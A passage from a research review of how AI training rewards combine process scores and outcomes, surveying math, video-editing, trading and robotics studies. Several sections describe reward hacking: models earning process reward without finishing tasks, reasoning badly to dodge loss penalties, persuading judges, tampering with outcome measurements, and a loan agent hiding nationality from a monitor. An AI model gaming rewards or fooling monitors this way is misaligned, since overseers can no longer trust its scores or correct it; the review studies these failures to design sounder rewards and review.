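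Some of the models' errors look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

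The experts had advantages that the models lacked. They had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the benchmark kept only clear preferences. Before discussion, and across all levels of confidence, researchers agreed with one another on proposals for the same question just 53% of the time. Even a human expert might therefore give a very noisy signal as an overseer who had to approve every step of a research project, including the close calls.

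Experts can also be wrong about which proposals would work, and nobody carried out the proposals to check. If safety researchers share a prejudice against strange ideas, a model that matched their judgments perfectly would reject the same promising long shots and still get full marks on TASTE. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Conference reviewers normally read a paper's results as well as its methods, so these labels may contain outcome bias, like the ratings of the referees who thought identical methods were better when the results were positive.

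AI models might judge plans better once early results arrive, but TASTE can't show whether they do because its proposals have no results. Researchers could find out by having the same model judge the same plans before and after seeing early results. They could then carry out a random sample of the plans, including some that the model rated poorly both times.

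## Ways to combine process and outcome in an AI system's reward

A developer can judge an AI system's work both in advance and by its results, and include both judgments in the training reward. A process reward scores the system's steps or reasoning, while an outcome reward scores only the final result.

Suppose a language model makes two attempts at a math problem. One is clumsy but reaches the right answer, and a judge gives its reasoning 0.5 out of 1. The other is fluent but wrong, and the judge gives it 0.9. The rule for combining the judge's score with the correctness of the answer determines which attempt training reinforces.

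Most recent experiments on such rules use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average.

### Adding the two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

*R* = *λ* · *R*_process + (1 − *λ*) · *R*_outcome,

where *λ* is the weight on process. The clumsy correct attempt earns 0.5*λ* + (1 − *λ*), and the fluent wrong one earns 0.9*λ*. The wrong attempt therefore earns more once *λ* is above about 0.71.

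*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared several weightings of process and outcome rewards for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Weight on process | Correct answers on 1,319 test problems |
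|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |

Giving the process reward more weight generally improved results, but a weight of 0.1 gave worse results than no process reward. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the process and outcome rewards conflicted, though the four-point gap could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

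A high process weight was fairly safe here because the scorer compared the model's calculations with a correct solution, so fluent but wrong reasoning earned little reward. The process reward also already included much of the outcome, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer.

Even so, training on process alone made the solutions less coherent. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with a process weight of 0.9. The process-only model's solutions were also about 6.5 steps longer than the reference solutions, and sometimes repetitive.

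A process reward can do more harm when the model can earn it without finishing the job. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers. One AI judge scored each of the model's turns. The outcome score came from an automatic comparison with the real trailer, a different AI judge, or both, depending on the task.

With outcome rewards alone, the average score on 81 new tasks rose from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding process rewards with a fixed weight of 0.5 gave only 0.334. The model trained with both rewards learned to inspect more footage and use more tools, and it ran out of its budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. Late in training, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

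Zhao and colleagues got their best result, 0.447, by reducing the process weight to zero partway through training. Most of the gain came from the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions. The score there was 0.293 instead of 0.201. Process rewards seem to have helped early in training. But the researchers decided when to phase them out after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a different task would have to work out the timing for that task.

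### Paying for process only when the answer is right

A developer can also stop fluent wrong answers from earning anything. The rule that Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use for math problems is

*s* = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, *p*/4) if the answer is correct, and *s* = 0 if it is wrong,

where *p* is an AI judge's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct answer earns 0.7 with the worst possible reasoning and 1 with reasoning rated 4 or higher. This kind of rule is called a gate, because process credit gets through only when the outcome is good.

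With this gate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the test problems. It solved 41.30% when wrong answers could earn partial credit, and 39.13% with an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers trained on 105 of the dataset's 151 problems, which leaves 46 for testing, so the gate's advantage over the weighted sum is only about three problems. A more persuasive finding is that, without a gate, 34.2% of the model's wrong answers received a process rating of at least 3. Many of the problems ask for a proof, so an AI judge also decides whether the answer is correct by comparing it with a human solution, and the gate is only as reliable as that judge.

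Other projects have had similar results. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training AI judges that can use tools to look things up. The judges get credit for tool use only when their final judgment is correct. They searched too much when they got that credit regardless of the judgment, and too little when only outcomes were rewarded. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), giving process rewards for wrong judgments made little difference at first, but later in training the reward stalled or declined.

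A gate limits the damage a process score can do, but doesn't make the score useful. *Thyme* (2025), on models that reason about images, uses the rule

*R* = result × (1 + 0.5 × extra reward) + 0.5 × format reward,

which pays the extra reward only if the result earns something. Using a score for the quality of the reasoning as the extra reward lowered performance. Rewarding consistency between the reasoning and the answer raised it.

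The gate also provides no guidance when nearly every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that a gate stopped a model from raising its reward by getting worse at its task, but warns that on a very hard task the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing. It suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, or starting with easier problems.

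A gate, which rewards a sound process only when the outcome is also good, suits mathematics because a wrong answer proves that there was a mistake somewhere. If a hospital used a gate to reward doctors, they would get nothing for a sound decision whenever the patient died.

### Comparing failed attempts with one another

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep some process credit for failed attempts but make it relative. Let *Sᵢ* be the process score of attempt *i*, and let *μ* be the average process score of the failed attempts at the same problem. The adjusted score is

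*S̃ᵢ* = *Sᵢ* if attempt *i* succeeded, and *S̃ᵢ* = *Sᵢ* − *μ* if it failed.

The training signal is then *A*_outcome + *λS̃ᵢ*, where *A*_outcome is how many standard deviations the attempt's outcome is above or below the group's average. Subtracting the average is called centring. Failed attempts get no process bonus on average, but the better ones still rank above the worse ones.

In one example, a model had to find the largest possible value of an expression with four variables. It wrongly assumed that all four were equal, but its argument was tidy and received a process score of 0.736. The failed attempts averaged 0.643, and centring subtracted this average, reducing the model's bonus to 0.093.

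Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 74.9% of the problems in the MATH-500 test with this method, and 69.7% with the better of two outcome-only methods. Without centring, it solved 67.8%, so the same process scores reduced accuracy below the outcome-only result when wrong answers could receive them in full.

A bonus shared by all failed attempts makes failing more likely. Centring removes that effect, which is probably why it helps. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring only makes training less noisy and doesn't change its average direction, but this can't be right in general.

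Unlike a gate, centring still gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails. The outcomes are then all the same, so the whole signal comes from the process scores. This could help a model begin to learn on hard problems, but on those problems it learns only to get higher process scores.

### Putting the two scores on a common scale

Training on process scores alone can fail completely. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *PRPO*, and the model's answers got shorter until they were meaningless strings. They hypothesize that below-average scores on early steps make the whole opening of a solution less likely, and that one good step later can't make up for this. The process-only model on the grade-school problems didn't collapse, perhaps because its scorer checked each calculation against a known solution.

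PRPO, which stands for process relative policy optimization, combines the signals for each segment of a solution. A scoring model gives the segment a score *r* between 0 and 1, which the method converts to

*z* = (*r* − 0.5) / 0.289.

The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The signal for the segment is *z* + *β*, where *β* is the attempt's outcome minus the group's average outcome.

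Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so the average outcome is 0.25. Every segment of a correct attempt then gains 0.75, and every segment of a wrong one loses 0.25. A segment that scores 0.9 has a *z* of about 1.38, so it ends up with 1.13 in a wrong attempt. A segment that scores 0.5 has a *z* of 0, so it ends up with 0.75 in a correct attempt. PRPO therefore makes the process and outcome signals comparable in size but doesn't guarantee that the outcome dominates.

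On MATH-500, PRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 61.2% with outcome rewards alone to 64.4%. Adding the average process score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, and PURE, an earlier method that relies on the lowest-scoring step, gave 64.2%. PRPO's lead over these two methods is only one or two answers out of 500. The choice of where to split solutions into segments mattered far more. PRPO normally splits each solution where the model was least certain of its next word. Splitting at random places instead reduced accuracy to 2.4%, and splitting at equal intervals reduced it to 29.8%.

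### When process scores have helped

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many process rewards and found none that worked. They trained three small Qwen models on algebra and logic puzzles, half of which had no valid solution. They divided the models' reasoning by sentence, by line or by marked step, and scored it with AI judges, with rules that checked intermediate values, or with measures of the model's uncertainty. They give no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any came to working.

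The difficulty of the puzzles may explain the failure, because a process score has little to reward when a model almost never makes real progress. Before training, the models solved less than 1% of the algebra puzzles that had a solution. Outcome-only training then taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the puzzles. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised one model's accuracy on the algebra set to 99.3%.

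Exact checks give better results. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a tiny model to find routes through a network. Its process reward gave one point for reaching the destination and subtracted one for every move between unconnected points. A rule checked whether each connection existed, so there was no judge for the model to fool. The model learned by estimating the value of each possible move. Those estimates were biased with only outcome rewards, and the process reward removed the bias.

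Learned scorers can help too. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), an AI agent for data analysis trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, better than an agent trained on outcomes alone. After 200 training steps, the outcome-only agent's answers had become less varied and its reward had stopped rising.

Process rewards have helped most when the scores were accurate and the model could already make some progress. The models in the math, video and puzzle experiments had at most nine billion parameters, and a more capable model might be better at finding a scorer's mistakes.

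### How much the scorers can see

Most of these experiments use answers that a program can check. The scorer usually reads the whole attempt, including the final answer, so these are not staged blind designs like the review of the stroke case. Staging is also less useful in mathematics, where luck plays little part and a perfect check of every step would already show whether the answer was right.

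Some scorers receive less information. In the centring experiment, the scorer rated each step using only the problem and the solution up to that point, and changing the later text did not change the score. The video judge rated each turn using the preceding work and the immediate response of the editing tools. But a scorer that works step by step still receives the answer at the last step.

Seeing the final answer may affect how a model scores the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models that judge reasoning. They rejected 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those that ended in a right one. This resembles outcome bias, but a wrong answer is also legitimate evidence of a flaw, and the errors in the two sets may not have been equally obvious. A cleaner test would show the judges the same reasoning with the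 answer hidden.

*OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models reason about images that contain text, comes close to hiding the outcome from the judge. The designers tell the judge not to evaluate the final answer, remove information that would reveal whether that answer is correct, and score it separately. They use the process scores to study mismatches between reasoning and answers, not to train a model.

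The closest published training design involves the stock market, where luck matters a lot. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose Chinese shares from daily news. An AI judge gave a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how consistent the evidence, reasoning and decision were with one another. The judge's instructions didn't include the shares' return *r* over the next ten days, which entered the reward only through a formula.

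The obvious formula, *r* × *s*, had a flaw. A loss of 4% counts as −4 with perfect reasoning and as 0 with worthless reasoning, so the model can escape the penalty by reasoning badly. With this rule, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades but only 0.578 on losing ones. The researchers' preferred rule is

*r* × (0.5 + *s*) for a gain, and *r* × (2 − *s*) for a loss.

A 4% gain counts as 6 if the reasoning is perfect and 2 if it is worthless. A 4% loss counts as −4 or −8 respectively, so better reasoning raises the reward for the same gain or loss.

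In a four-month test on Chinese shares, a model trained with this rule and one trained on returns alone both gained about 38%. But the reasoning score was 0.97 with the rule and 0.44 with returns alone, so the process score kept the reasoning sound without reducing profit. The evidence that the skill carries over to other markets is weaker. On US shares, the model trained with the rule gained 15.3% and the one trained on returns alone gained 12.6%, but the untrained model gained 16.9%.

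Sun and colleagues separate the judgment from the result, but their judge doesn't forecast whether a trade will succeed, and nothing locks its score. A judge model may also have learned past share prices from its training data. No published method appears to lock a blind forecast of success, reveal the outcome and then combine the two in an AI system's reward.

### A reward with a locked forecast

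A hypothetical example, which does not describe any published system, shows how such a reward would behave. A judge reads a plan before anyone tries it and locks a forecast *p*, the probability that it will succeed. The outcome *y* is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent that proposed the plan earns

(1 − *b*)*p* + *by*,

where *b* is the weight on the outcome. With *b* = 0.5, the rewards for a sound plan and a weak plan are:

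| Plan | Forecast | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In a single trial, a weak plan that succeeds by luck earns more than a sound plan that fails. If the forecasts are right and the two results are independent, this happens 8% of the time, and the sound plan earns more in the other 92%. With an outcome reward alone, the sound plan would earn more only 48% of the time, and the two would tie 44% of the time. Adding the forecast to the reward makes it much easier to learn which plan is better.

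When the forecast is right, the average reward is *p* for any *b*, so putting less weight on the outcome only reduces noise. When *b* is below about 0.29, the sound plan always gets the higher reward.

The outcome is most valuable when the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge gives an unconventional plan a 0.3 chance, but it succeeds 90% of the time. If *b* is the weight on the outcome, the plan's average reward is 0.3 + 0.6*b*, which is 0.6 when *b* is 0.5. A conventional plan that the judge correctly rates at 0.8 earns 0.8 on average, so the agent learns to prefer the worse plan. The unconventional plan earns more only if *b* is above about 0.83, which leaves little weight for the judge.

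Correcting the opposite mistake takes a smaller *b*. If an agent persuades the judge to forecast 0.95 for a plan that works half the time, the plan earns 0.95 − 0.45*b* on average, which is less than 0.8 when *b* is above a third.

Now suppose a third plan tampers with the measurement so that it always records a success. The judge is suspicious and gives it 0.3. It earns 0.3 + 0.7*b*, which is more than 0.8 once *b* is above about 0.71. Any weight high enough to make the unconventional plan earn more than the sound one therefore does the same for tampering. No choice of *b* solves this, because an unrecognized discovery and a successful trick can give the formula the same inputs, a low forecast from the judge and a recorded success.

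### Paying the agent on outcomes or retraining the judge

Instead of paying the agent for outcomes, a developer could set *b* to zero and use outcomes only to improve the judge's forecasts. One lucky result would then have little effect. Suppose the judge's forecast of 0.3 carries as much weight as ten past cases with three successes. One success raises the forecast only to 4/11, or about 0.36. After *n* trials of the unconventional plan, the forecast is on average

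(3 + 0.9*n*) / (10 + *n*),

which passes 0.8 after 50 trials. From then on, the agent earns more for the unconventional plan than for the conventional one.

The developer would have to run those trials on a random sample of low-rated plans, because an agent whose only reward is the judge's forecast will learn to stop proposing plans that the judge rates at 0.3. An organization can check its human reviewers in the same way.

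A method for training robots already updates a scorer from outcomes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a model to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones and update it after every new attempt. The robot's reward at each step is

outcome + *λ* · log(*w*⁺/*w*⁻),

where *w*⁺ is how often the current situation and action occur at that point in successful attempts, and *w*⁻ is how often they occur in failed ones. The method also caps the size of the logarithm. By Bayes' rule, *w*⁺/*w*⁻ equals the odds of success for attempts that include the action, divided by the odds for all attempts. If half of all attempts succeed but 80% of those with a certain grip do, the ratio is 4, and the robot earns a bonus for using that grip.

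The bonus made training about twice as fast for one type of robot-control model. Tsao and colleagues also prove that it doesn't change which behavior is best, provided that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Under that assumption, chance can't affect the result once an attempt begins. The method also worked on real robots, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold. But the robot's reward still includes the outcome, so the experiments don't show what happens when outcomes affect only the scorer.

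Retraining the judge can gradually bring back the exploitation of a flawed outcome measure. In the example, the plan that tampers with the measurement records a success every time, so its forecast after *n* trials is (3 + *n*)/(10 + *n*). This reaches 0.8 after 25 trials, half as many as the good plan needs. The judge would then approve of tampering, and the agent would learn to do it. The *MONA* loan experiment showed a faster version of this, with approval based directly on outcomes.

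The slower route still has two advantages. First, if the reward depends only on the judge's reading of the plan, an agent gains nothing by secretly tampering while it carries out the plan. Tampering raises the reward only if the judge can recognize it in the plan and has learned to favor it. Second, the developer can inspect the judge between rounds of training. The developer could compare the old and new judges' forecasts for the same plans, then examine the plans whose forecasts rose most before using the new judge to train any agent. By contrast, an agent rewarded directly for outcomes has already begun to learn a trick by the time anyone looks.

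These advantages depend on someone doing the inspection. If the system retrains the judge automatically after every attempt, the delay may only postpone the problem.

### Sending disagreements to a person

A person could examine only the cases where the forecast and the outcome disagree. Suppose the judge correctly gives 900 plans a 0.8 chance of success. It gives another 100 plans a 0.3 chance, but ten of those really have a 0.9 chance. On average, 180 of the highly rated plans will fail and 36 of the low-rated ones will succeed.

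Reviewing all 216 disagreements would take about a fifth of the work of reviewing everything, but most would be ordinary bad luck. The 36 surprising successes are a better place to start. About nine of them would come from the ten underrated plans, so a quarter of these cases would reveal a mistake by the judge, compared with a tenth of all low-rated plans.

The reviewer still can't tell from one success whether a plan was good or lucky. If the plans are easy to repeat, the reviewer could run each of the 36 five more times. An underrated plan would succeed four or five times on average, while a plan that deserved its 0.3 would succeed once or twice. Repetition wouldn't expose tampering, which would succeed every time, so the reviewer also has to check how each plan succeeded. The developer could then retrain the judge on the genuine discoveries, and exclude the tampered results while fixing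 the measurement.

Some training methods do the opposite and discard attempts when the process and outcome evaluations are inconsistent. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe an earlier method, PROF, that does this. Such filtering makes sense in mathematics, where a high process score for a wrong answer usually means that the scorer made a mistake. In work that involves luck or an unreliable outcome measure, the same filter could discard the cases a developer would learn most from.

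A reviewer who sees only the cases where the judge and the outcome measure disagree will miss any trick that scores well with both. In the *MONA* loan experiment, for example, the disguised nationality got past the monitor and still produced high scores. The developer should therefore also send the reviewer a random sample of cases where the two agree.

Those extra cases also keep the reviewer from guessing the outcome, as cases with good outcomes do in a hospital's review. The reviewer, whether a person or an AI, should record a verdict before seeing the forecast or the outcome. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that an earlier score can reach a later reviewer as a tag on a revision, a label from a previous stage or a leftover from the model's own last evaluation. The developer therefore has to remove all of these before the second review begins.
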